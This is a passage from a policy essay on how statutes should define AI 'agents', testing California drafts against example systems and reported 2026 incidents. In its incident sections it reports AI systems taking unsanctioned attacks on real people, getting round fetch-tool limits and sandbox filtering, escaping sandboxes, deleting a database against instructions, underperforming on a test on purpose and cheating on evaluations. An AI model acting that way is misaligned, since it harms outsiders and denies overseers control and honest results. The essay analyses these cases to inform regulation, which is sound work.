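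Examples after "including" are safer when technology is changing quickly, and they limit the damage from a badly drafted item. A closed list gives companies more certainty, which matters more when they face penalties. A statute can use both, with examples in the general definition and a closed list in each duty. A regulator could then update a closed list without reopening the general definition.

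The committee is right to prefer wording about what a system does, but functional wording can be just as hard to check as technical wording. An inspector would struggle to establish that a system "adapts to changing conditions" to the required degree. She can, however, check its account permissions to see whether it can send a payment, even if the developer replaces the language model with something else. It is therefore better to describe what the system can change than to describe its design or its general abilities.

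An exclusion is worth having only if it removes something that the main definition covers but that falls outside the definition's purpose. For an inventory of agents, neither version of California's exclusion clearly does this, and deleting the exclusion would be simpler than clarifying it.

China and California both separated the general definition from most of the duties, while the EU did not define agents. Separating them makes mistakes about what counts as an agent less consequential and lets each regulator add conditions for its own field, but regulators may fail to add them. A general definition could guard against this by stating that it creates no duties by itself and that any law imposing duties on agents must specify which agents it covers.

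With these changes, the July text might define agentic AI as an AI system that can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one, and can thereby change something outside itself, including by running code, making purchases or altering records. This version avoids the undefined term "agents", covers a single system as well as a group, and includes the hospital agent on its closed network. Because it requires a series of actions, it still excludes a program that makes one large bank transfer based on a model's output, so a duty about payments would need a separate trigger.

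## Whether to keep the word "agent"

A drafter who has decided which systems her rule covers still has to name them. Calling them "agents" helps companies and the public find the rule, but readers may take the word to mean things her definition leaves out.

### Changing the subject

Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that an exact scientific concept often fails to answer the question people were asking with the everyday one. He compared offering the exact concept to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he would like to understand the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that the objection is narrower than usually thought and concerns philosophical puzzles, in which an argument looks sound but its conclusion looks unacceptable. To solve such a puzzle, a philosopher has to explain what is wrong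 with the argument and why it looked right. For example, if a room feels warm to one person and cold to another, a thermometer reading doesn't explain why we feel driven to ask whether the room is really warm or cold.

Suppose a statute defines an agent as an AI system that can use its tools to change something outside itself. This definition changes the subject for a philosopher who wonders whether such a system intends anything, but it is much more useful to a legislator who worries that software may empty an account before anyone can stop it.

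Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, answers this kind of objection by arguing that what a concept covers can change while the concept still serves its purpose. Her example is the metre. People have redefined it at least six times since 1798 to make it more stable and precise, and we can still sensibly talk of one concept of the metre. She acknowledges that this is an easy case, because people stipulated the metre for an agreed use. Prinzing (2018), in *The Revisionist's Rubric*, also argues that the objection fails if the old concept survives the change, and his test for this is whether its function stays the same.

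By that test, the tool-access definition succeeds in identifying systems that can do damage directly, but not systems that pursue a goal past obstacles. A programming agent that reports a missing password and one that steals it may have the same tools. A court also could not use the definition to determine whom a system acts for. Prinzing takes persistent disagreement about a concept's function as evidence that people are using different concepts. People seem to be doing this with "agent", which is a reason to consider several terms.

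Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, argues that historical and causal links between uses of a word keep people on the same topic. He rejects the view that sameness of function does this, because someone may want to revise a concept's function too. Continuity also depends partly on what the people in a conversation accept and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them. Two people who mean slightly different things by "family" can therefore still disagree about families. There are limits, which McPherson and Plunkett (2024) illustrate with a proposal that "justice" should mean shoes.

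The tool-access definition easily passes Cappelen's test, but so would some bad definitions. The United Nations convention against torture covers severe physical or mental pain or suffering. In 2002, lawyers at the US Department of Justice argued that physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of organ failure or death to count. Officials applying these two definitions to the same interrogation would be discussing the same topic, yet the narrower definition would exclude many of the people the ban was meant to protect. A drafter learns more by asking whether a definition serves the term's function, because a bad definition can fail that test.

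### Control over meaning

Even a good definition may not catch on, a difficulty philosophers call the implementation problem. Cappelen doubts that anyone has much control over what words mean, because meaning depends on past events and on billions of uses by other people. We also don't know exactly how those facts combine to produce a meaning. California's legislators, for example, could not make English speakers reserve "agent" for systems with write access, and companies would go on using the word in their advertisements.

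A statute can avoid most of this problem because it only has to fix the word's meaning within its own text. A technical standard can do the same for companies that adopt it, and a journal for authors who want to publish there. In *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, Deutsch (2020) objects that stipulation is easy but has little value as a method of philosophy. That may be right, but a statutory definition gets its value from the duties attached to it. If a statute requires agents to be tested, for example, a company has to test any product that meets the definition, whatever its engineers call the product.

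In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2022) argue that some fields need institutions with the power to enforce a shared technical vocabulary. They also see liberal and democratic reasons to keep conceptual change difficult by default. These reasons favour limiting a stipulated definition to the text that needs it.

Being able to enforce a definition doesn't give people a reason to accept it. Queloz (2022) argues in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* that precision alone usually won't persuade them unless they already want it. The philosopher Céline Henne recommends working from the bottom up, starting with a practical problem. For "agent", this could mean basing the definition on the permission records that engineers already keep.

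### How ordinary meaning affects a defined term

People who accept a definition may still fail to reason with it consistently. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2025) asks how well competent thinkers can reason with the new senses that conceptual engineers often give to familiar words. For instance, an office manager filling in an inventory of "agents" might read a definition that plainly covers the invoicing program and still leave it out because it "only does what it's told".

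Judges have more practice with definitions, but ordinary meaning can influence them too. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal law defined "chemical weapon" so broadly that, read literally, it covered almost any toxic chemical used to hurt someone. The US Supreme Court held that the law did not apply, mainly because Congress must be clear before it takes over the policing of local crime from the states. But the majority also considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", and said that doing so was not unusual when a definition reaches much further than that meaning. Justice Scalia objected that the definition was clear and the Court should have applied it.

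Four years later, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Court followed a definition narrower than ordinary usage. Paul Somers had reported suspected violations of securities law to his managers and lost his job. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the statute defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Court held that the statute's protection against retaliation did not cover him.

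These two cases suggest that a definition of "agent" is more at risk when it is wider than ordinary usage than when it is narrower, though two cases are weak evidence, and *Bond* also involved the powers of the states. Suppose a statute's definition of "agent" covered a program that makes one bank transfer on a model's output without anyone's approval. The company could argue that nobody would call this an agent and that legislators can't have meant to include it. It could not make that argument about "covered system", which has no ordinary meaning. The drawback is that the regulator couldn't appeal to ordinary meaning either, even in cases where it would have supported the regulator's reading.

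### Responsibility and the word "agent"

"Agent" can suggest that a system is responsible for what it does, but many philosophers separate agency from responsibility. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) uses Christian List and Philip Pettit's account, on which an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act when the two differ. Even a simple robot can meet these conditions. To be morally responsible, an agent must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

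Dai argues that AI systems do not meet these conditions, and questions in particular whether they have the control that many harms would require. Dai also does not count AI as an ethical agent on the rival view that agency means making decisions according to one's own desires. The shop's refund system might count as an agent on List and Pettit's account, since it registers a complaint and acts to settle it. But the shop chose the refund limit and can withdraw the system's access, so there is good reason to hold the shop responsible.

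Writers don't always keep these ideas apart. One of the 33 philosophy papers reviewed in *(No) Separation of Concerns* moves from blameworthy acts to agents to autonomy within a few sentences. The review also cites a writer who expressly uses "AI agent" as a technical term that doesn't imply moral agency. Moral standing is also a separate matter. We can wrong a baby, who is not a moral agent, and a company can act through its directors without anyone supposing that it can suffer.

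Some evidence suggests that the wording affects how people assign responsibility. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The language changed how humanlike the system seemed, which affected how people divided credit among the artists and technologists. But the descriptions differed by more than one word, and people may judge a painting differently from a mistaken payment. A drafter could test the term more directly by describing the same harmful incident to two groups, changing only "agent" to "covered system", and asking whom they blame.

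Calling a program an "agent" can increase a company's legal responsibility, since an agent's authorised acts generally bind the principal. It might also let the company avoid responsibility by arguing that the program exceeded its authority. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is an instrument of the person using it. A statute that calls programs agents should therefore make clear whether it changes that rule.

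A neutral name would not stop companies from trying to shift blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The airline made this argument even though everyone called the system a chatbot, so a statute would do better to state who is responsible than to avoid the word "agent". UK regulators have already told businesses that consumer law applies to them when they supply AI agents.

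### California's SB 1159

California's SB 1159 is an example of a disclaimer about status. The law excludes AI systems, "autonomous agents" and robots from the meaning of words such as "person" in open-government statutes. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), the Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on 13 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0 a week later.

The bill was a response to suspected fraud in public comments. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Southern California's air quality authority received what appeared to be more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it created barriers to participation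 but did little about fraud. The committee proposed amendments to let people use AI for their own participation and to ban false claims that a person took part. Both are in the final law.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, also contains a finding that open-government laws presuppose participants with consciousness, moral agency and deliberative judgment, and that AI systems lack these. The rule can be justified without this claim, because a flood of automated comments would burden an agency whether or not the sender was conscious, and the public records law counts corporations as persons. Leaving consciousness out of the text would help the disclaimer outlast disputes about whether machines have it.

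Another clause in SB 1159 worth copying states that the changes do not imply that "person" includes AI in any other law. Without it, a lawyer might argue that because legislators said AI is not a person under seven laws, it could be a person under an eighth.

### Three ways to name the systems

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests testing how much a dispute depends on a word by dropping the word and seeing whether people still disagree. Suppose a regulator and a shop argue about whether the shop's refund system is an agent. Without the word, they might agree that the system can pay £50 without approval but still disagree about whether the shop should have to test it. A better definition of "agent" would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about the shop's duty. If they no longer disagreed about anything, their dispute would have been only about the word.

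Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed term with a separate term for each of its senses. A statute could have rules for "systems that can make payments", "systems operating without approval" and "systems acting for a consumer". One product might fall under all three, but a company could see from each name which property to check. Separate terms suit laws that attach different duties to different properties, and researchers who need to state exactly what they tested. They become cumbersome when a single duty applies to every system, and small companies would have to learn several terms.

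"Covered system" works better for a single duty with penalties. Readers can't guess its meaning, so they have to look up the definition, and ordinary usage gives a court no reason to narrow that definition. But a shop owner who can't guess the meaning may not realise that the rule applies to her. The term may also mean different things in different statutes, so people who work with several laws could easily confuse the meanings.

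Keeping "agent" makes most sense for inventories and public guidance, where people need to recognise what the text is about and mistakes do little harm. A disclaimer could say that the word does not imply intention, legal personhood or authority to bind anyone, and that it does not reduce the responsibility of whoever supplies or uses the system. A clause like the one in SB 1159 could add that this implies nothing about other laws. The disclaimer would help in court, but many people will hear about the rule without reading the disclaimer.

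A legislator could also combine the approaches and use "AI agents" in official guidance but "covered system" in the provisions that impose duties. Companies searching for rules on agents would find the guidance and could learn from it that they should check whether their software can make payments without approval, even if they have never thought of it as an agent.

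## Testing a draft against real systems and incidents

A drafter can test how well a definition works by applying it to particular systems. She first lists some systems and writes down which ones it should cover, given its purpose. Next she applies the draft to each one as literally as a company's lawyer would. She then counts the systems it misses and those it wrongly covers, changes the wording, and tries again.

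She should decide what the purpose requires before applying the draft, because it is easy to justify a verdict after seeing it. A second person should apply the draft separately. If the two reach different verdicts on a system they both understand, inspectors will probably disagree about it too.

### Ten systems and four drafts

Suppose a legislator wants a definition of "agent" for two purposes. One is to impose a duty to test AI systems that could do serious damage through actions no person has properly checked. The other is to inventory an organisation's AI systems that use tools or change anything outside themselves.

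Some details of the ten systems below affect the results. The trading program trades shares by fixed rules its programmers wrote. The chatbot with search runs one search and then answers. Both coding systems have a shell and internet access, but the coding assistant asks its user before running each command, and the user cannot turn this off. In the group of workers, a planning program sends small jobs over the internet to other programs, each of which runs for a few minutes and shuts down. The research model has a shell inside a sandbox that its developer believes has no internet connection.

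Russell and Norvig's definition covers anything that people can view as perceiving and acting on an environment. The June and July texts are versions of SB 1106. The fourth draft is hypothetical and covers any model that, in its scaffold, completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. We assume that the two coding systems and the research model can do this.

| System | Should the testing duty cover it? | Should the inventory cover it? | Russell and Norvig | June text | July text | One-day horizon |
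|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rule-based trading program | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot without tools | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with search | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coding assistant, each step approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent with a shell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
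| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Group of short-lived workers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research model in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. The trading program could lose a lot of money, but engineers can read its rules in advance, and it probably isn't AI under California's definition because it doesn't infer anything. The June text probably misses the robotaxi because driving doesn't involve getting outside a network or shell. The July text covers the research model only if the text's unclear exclusion doesn't apply. The one-day draft misses the group because a tester would run one worker at a time.

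The testing duty should cover the coding assistant because a person's approval is a weak safeguard, but the July text does not cover it because the assistant waits for consent. The July text would cover a system that is only instructed to wait, since nothing prevents it from proceeding. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites such a case from 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives despite instructions not to proceed without approval.

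| Draft | Testing duty: missed | Testing duty: wrongly covered | Inventory: missed | Inventory: wrongly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| June text | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| July text | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One-day horizon | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

### What the errors cost

On this list, the July text does better than the June text and the one-day horizon for both purposes, because it misses fewer systems and wrongly covers none. The choice between the July text and Russell and Norvig's definition depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong inclusion. For the testing duty, Russell and Norvig's definition wrongly covers four systems and the July text misses one, so Russell and Norvig's is better only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a wrong inclusion. For the inventory, Russell and Norvig's definition wrongly covers three systems and the July text misses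 two, so Russell and Norvig's is better if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad.

Suppose a safety test costs £50,000 and missing a system that needed one costs £150,000 on average. A miss then costs three times as much as a wrong inclusion, and the July text is better for the testing duty. For an inventory, suppose an entry costs £100 of staff time and a missing entry costs £1,000 on average, because nobody knows whom to call when the system fails. A miss then costs ten times as much as a wrong inclusion, which favours Russell and Norvig's definition for the inventory.

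These sums count every row of the table once, but an organisation may have thousands of thermostats and no robotaxis. If a state government had 3,000 thermostats, listing them would cost £300,000. If the July text missed 50 chatbots and coding assistants in the same offices, that would cost £50,000, so the July text would be better after all. An entry in California's inventory could cost much more than £100, because the committee's amended text asks for the decisions a system can make or support, the alternatives to using it, research on how well it works, the data it uses and the measures against its risks.

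The drafter can avoid most of this waste by limiting Russell and Norvig's definition to AI systems. That should exclude the thermostat and the trading program, leaving one error, the wrong inclusion of the chatbot without tools. For the testing duty, she could delete the July text's words about not waiting for instruction or consent. The text would then cover the coding assistant, leaving no errors on this list.

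However, a perfect score on the ten systems she used to revise the draft is weak evidence, because she chose the changes to fit them. She should hold back some cases and test them only at the end. One might be the program that makes a single large bank transfer, which the revised July text would still miss because the program doesn't split a goal into tasks.

The ranking can also depend on a single judgment. If the legislator leaves robotaxis to road safety regulators, covering them counts as a wrong inclusion. For the testing duty, the original July text would then have one miss and one wrong inclusion, while the June text would have only one miss and so would be better. The drafter should therefore publish her reason for each verdict, so that people can see which ones the result depends on.

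### AISI's test in July

A drafter's own list of test cases contains only the systems she thought of, so she should also test her definition on real incidents. For each one, she can ask whether the definition would have covered the system before the incident, and whether the property that made the system fit the definition also caused the incident. This method mainly finds systems the definition wrongly leaves out, and is a poor way to find those it wrongly includes, because people rarely report a system that ran without trouble.

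The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered one such incident on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, staff had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

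Russell and Norvig's definition and both California texts would have covered this agent before the test, because it could plan, run code and reach the internet. The one-day draft almost certainly would have too. Coverage alone would not have helped, and neither would a duty to test the model before release, because AISI was already doing that. A duty to contain the test and monitor it live would have been more useful, and AISI has since begun introducing both kinds of protection.

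AISI enabled internet access for the whole exercise, so access made the attack possible but does not explain why some models attacked and others didn't. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3 percent), and the other five models in none of 44. The comparison is imperfect because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used, and because faulty prompts in some runs made it seem that the challenge had no permitted solution. But AISI reports that agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

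Later experiments support the view that the model itself was part of the cause. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic had reported something similar about earlier incidents. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

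A tool criterion would therefore have covered the right system for a good reason, but it would have treated all seven models alike. It would also give the same result if a product's model changed but its tools did not. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so replacing an older model with Astra could make a product more dangerous.

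### Actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour of four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool for fetching web pages.

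Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that began "I may have information regarding this case." Russell and Norvig's definition covers this system. The July text probably does too, since submitting a form counts as acting in the world. But that text also requires the ability to split up or delegate goals, and outsiders can't check every condition because Anthropic withheld some details to protect the organisations involved.

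The one-day draft would probably not have covered Haiku 4.5. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same generation, at under eight hours, so Haiku's was very likely below that too. The ability to do a day's work played no part in the incident, since a person could submit the form in minutes.

The link-shortening case shows a problem with using tool access as a criterion. A link shortener gives a web page a second address that redirects to the original. Claude could use one to get around the fetching tool's stated limits, so an inspector needs to test such limits as well as read them.

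Anthropic could quickly change the model's access to real websites, and IANS reports that the company restricted some types of internet access during testing. Removing access doesn't make a model less inclined to work around restrictions, but it keeps the model from affecting other people's websites when it does. It can therefore make sense to base a duty on a property, such as access, that is only part of the cause of an incident.

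### OpenAI's pause in September

The June text would have done worst on an incident at OpenAI. On 20 September, a model in training was looking for a particular person, using clues from a blog post. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no live connection. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's report, the search tool returned irrelevant results, and the model wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It then inferred that the task might come from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored copy and searched them for the answer.

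The model also found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, explains that it could send queries through this system to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and later paused other work with its most capable models. (The pause ended on 1 October.)

OpenAI believed that this model could not meet the June text's condition about getting outside its network, so its lawyers would have concluded that the text didn't apply. Because of the gap, the model may have met the condition all along, but nobody could have acted on that before discovering the gap. The June text therefore covered the model only if a safeguard failed, even though a duty might have required OpenAI to test that same safeguard.

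Such failures may not be rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of internal tests that found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox tooling, but did find several configuration mistakes that models had used. A drafter should therefore ask what a system could do if one safeguard failed, not only what its settings are meant to allow.

The July text would probably have covered OpenAI's model because it could run code and change its approach in response to results. Here the property that brings the model under the definition is much closer to the cause of the incident, since the model reached the chatbot by trying one route after another. A gap in the filter would have mattered less if the model had stopped after its first failed search. The one-day draft might also have covered the model, but only if someone had measured its horizon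 before training finished.

OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This broad scope was based on tools and capability, so OpenAI didn't need to decide which models were agents. A broad definition made sense because OpenAI did not yet know whether it had closed the gap.

An earlier incident is relevant to the group of workers in the table. Kahn reports that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Testing one agent at a time could underestimate what such a group can do, so a draft based on task length should also apply to groups that share a job.

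### Harm without an agent

Some AI systems can cause serious harm without meeting the definition in either California text. A chatbot without tools may persuade someone to stop taking a medicine or to send money to a fraudster. AISI has studied how persuasive conversational AI is and how text-based models could help criminals commit fraud. Extending "agent" to every chatbot would cover these cases, but it would also cover millions of harmless conversations. Rules on medical advice, consumer protection and fraud can address the harm more directly.

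In military targeting, a system might only recommend actions to people. Suppose a program ranks 300 buildings by how likely they are to contain weapons, and an officer has five hours to approve or reject strikes on them, or one minute per building. If the program relied on old photographs, she might approve a strike on a building that has since become a school. The program runs no code outside itself and starts no strike, so neither California text would cover it. A duty that applied to any system used to recommend targets would cover it without a dispute about whether it is an agent. That duty could require recent evidence for each target and enough time to check it.

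A model can also give dangerous help in a single reply. Models can now solve some hard research problems from one prompt, so a specialist might get a way to break an encryption scheme just by asking for it. The model would use no tools, and the conversation could be over in minutes. The one-day draft might miss this case too, because a test of software tasks doesn't measure skill in cryptography.

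Capability thresholds are better suited to this danger. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. These thresholds apply whether or not the model is an agent, but applying them depends on the company's own tests.

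### Whether observable properties lose track of danger

Tool access, autonomy settings and task length are proxies for danger, chosen partly because inspectors can check them, and they may not track it. AISI's test is good evidence for this objection, because seven models with the same internet access behaved very differently. A regulator who measured danger by access would have rated them all the same. A company might also present a product as safe merely because it fell outside the definition.

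The best reply is that a trigger only has to select systems for closer examination, which can measure the danger. A trigger based on internet access without approval would have selected all seven models, and testing them would have revealed the difference between Mythos 5 and the rest. A trigger based on known misbehaviour would probably have selected none, since AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way.

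Training computation already serves as this kind of trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it depends on legal computation thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not. Regulators can use the amount of computation to identify models that may need attention, but they need other tests to establish what those models can do.

This reply works only if the examination is thorough. If each run of Mythos 5 had an independent 21 percent chance of an unsanctioned action, ten runs would reveal at least one about 90 percent of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3 percent, ten runs would reveal one only about a quarter of the time, and a tester would need about 80 runs for a 90 percent chance of seeing one. The runs weren't fully independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a short test could easily clear a model that misbehaves occasionally. AISI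 has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read what the models did as well as their scores.

The reply also doesn't help with systems that the trigger doesn't select, such as the targeting program. A legislator who uses tool access as the trigger for one duty therefore needs other triggers for harmful advice and dangerous knowledge. The legislator should also prevent companies from citing a system's exclusion from the duty as evidence that the system is safe.

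A duty that began at release would also have come too late for the three 2026 incidents, which happened during testing, training or internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a law could divide its duties the same way. The incidents are weaker evidence for heavy duties on ordinary products, because AISI had turned off safeguards that public products normally have and found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The deleted database shows that an ordinary coding agent can still do serious damage, but limiting its permissions and keeping a tested backup would address that danger more directly than the examination a laboratory's strongest model needs.

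## Gerrymandering, loopholes and revision

A definition may exclude a system because the drafter overlooked it, or because somebody wanted it excluded. A company facing an expensive duty may lobby for an exemption, redesign its product or describe it differently. A threshold that covers the right systems this year may also fail to do so next year, even if nobody tries to avoid it.

### Categories whose members share too little

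Politicians gerrymander an electoral district by drawing its boundary to favor their own party. Philosophers also call a category gerrymandered when its members have little in common beyond meeting its definition. John Stuart Mill's example was white things. If you know only that something is white, you can infer almost nothing else about it, but a chemist who has studied one sample of phosphorus knows a great deal about every other sample. Philosophers call categories like phosphorus natural kinds.

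In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that evidence alone doesn't determine which categories support predictions about new cases. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, other pieces probably do too, but one man in a room being a third son is no reason to think the others are. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things that are examined before 2030 and found to be green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined later to be blue. Goodman's explanation was that people have long made predictions with "green" but not with "grue".

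Suppose a statute defined an agent as any system with a shell, any chatbot with over a million users, or any robot. A regulator might discover that coding agents with a shell often search for passwords when something blocks them, but she would have learned nothing about a popular recipe chatbot or a robot lawnmower. The definition would be useless for research, since researchers want results from some agents to apply to others.

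A statute can tolerate more variety, because the members of a legal category need only share a reason for the duty. Export control lists can include both uranium and night-vision equipment because concern about military use justifies requiring a licence for each. A test of how a system behaves when something blocks its route to a goal makes sense for a coding agent and a shopping agent, but not for a recipe chatbot without tools.

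A definition based on tools meets this condition, but test results for one system may still not apply to another. In AISI's July test, seven models had the same internet access and behaved very differently. A regulator should therefore not accept a company's test of one agent as evidence about another that runs on a different model.

Exempting products already on sale would create a category that, like "grue", depends on a date. Two identical refund systems would be subject to different rules if a shop bought one in December and the other in January. A legislator might accept this for a year to give companies time to adjust, but the purchase date doesn't affect how much money either system could lose.

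### Exclusions that spare someone

A boundary can also be gerrymandered in the political sense, to spare an interested party. To check for this, a drafter can write down the definition's purpose and ask whether it justifies each exclusion. She doesn't need to find out who asked for the exclusion, which is often impossible. Saving companies money can be a legitimate reason, but then the exclusion should apply to every company with similar costs and risks.

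California's definition of "automated decision system" is a good case to try this on. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces it in its analysis of SB 1106. It covers processes derived from AI or statistics that produce a score, classification or recommendation, help make or replace discretionary decisions, and materially affect people. The state inventory covers high-risk systems, which are those involved in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on housing, jobs, credit and health care. The definition exempts the following software:

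- spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software;
- identity and access management tools;
- calculators;
- databases, datasets and other compilations of data.

The exemption for calculators is easy to justify, because adding up a rent bill involves no discretion. It is probably redundant, but it may save an office manager from wondering whether to list a calculator. Exempting firewalls and antivirus programs is also justified, since they classify network traffic and files and rarely decide anything about a person. Spam filters are a little less clear. A filter that discarded housing applications could do real harm, though it would do so by losing messages and not by assessing applicants.

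An exemption for databases is acceptable if "database" means only stored records. But suppose a company sells a list of tenants with a column of predictions about who will miss rent payments. The program that produced the predictions is not a database, yet the company might claim the exemption for the whole product. The drafter could prevent this by exempting databases "except for any score or recommendation they contain".

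Identity and access management tools don't clearly pass the test. Most let employees into their own accounts, and there is no reason to record those in the inventory. But a tool that checks the faces of people claiming benefits could wrongly block a claimant, and the inventory seems meant to cover effects like this. Limiting the exemption to tools that control staff access would fix the problem. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that a company lobbied for the broader wording, and the test would give the same result if one had.

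### Routes around a definition

A company can get around a time threshold by splitting up a job. Suppose a duty applies to systems that run for more than an hour without anyone stepping in, and a company has a job that would take its agent 16 hours. The company runs it as 32 half-hour calls. Each call reads the notes the previous one left, does its share of the work, updates the notes and shuts down. No call runs for more than an hour, but the agent has worked for 16 hours without anyone stepping in.

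The notes make the 32 calls a single job. If the calls were unrelated problems, METR would count them as a short task done 32 times, and a mistake in one would not affect the rest. Splitting a connected job carries a risk, because every call has to succeed. If each call had a 99 percent chance of success, all 32 would succeed about 72 percent of the time. At 95 percent per call, that falls to about 19 percent. But the company can reduce this risk by checking each result and repeating the calls that fail.

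A company can also appoint a nominal approver who clicks "yes" to everything. If she has 18 seconds for each action, she is not controlling the system, but the records will list her approval for every step. The July text of SB 1106 would encourage this because it seems not to cover a system designed to wait for consent.

A third method is to have another company supply the tools. One company sells a planning program that can't act, another sells a payment service that can't plan, and the customer connects them. An inspector who visits either company will find only half of the system, which is harmless on its own. This is hard to police because it is also an ordinary way to build software, and the companies may not be trying to avoid the rules.

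If a duty depends on a test score, a company may lower its system's score by, for instance, giving it a poor scaffold, too little computing time or unsuitable tasks. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models have poor visual perception. A model with an eight-hour software horizon might therefore have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes on a test that involves clicking through web pages. A rule that set a limit in hours without specifying the tasks would let the company choose the shorter figure.

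A model may also underperform on a test without its developer arranging it. In experiments that Apollo Research published in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Volkswagen set a precedent by fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted.

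The easiest way to avoid a definition is to relabel the product. A company might call its product an "agent" in advertisements and "workflow automation" in its filings. This does not work against a definition based on account permissions, but it may work against one based on the seller's stated purpose for the product. A seller could also relabel a product to fit a listed exemption, for example by describing face-checking software for benefit offices as an access management tool.

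### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves companies to judge for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" have had to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

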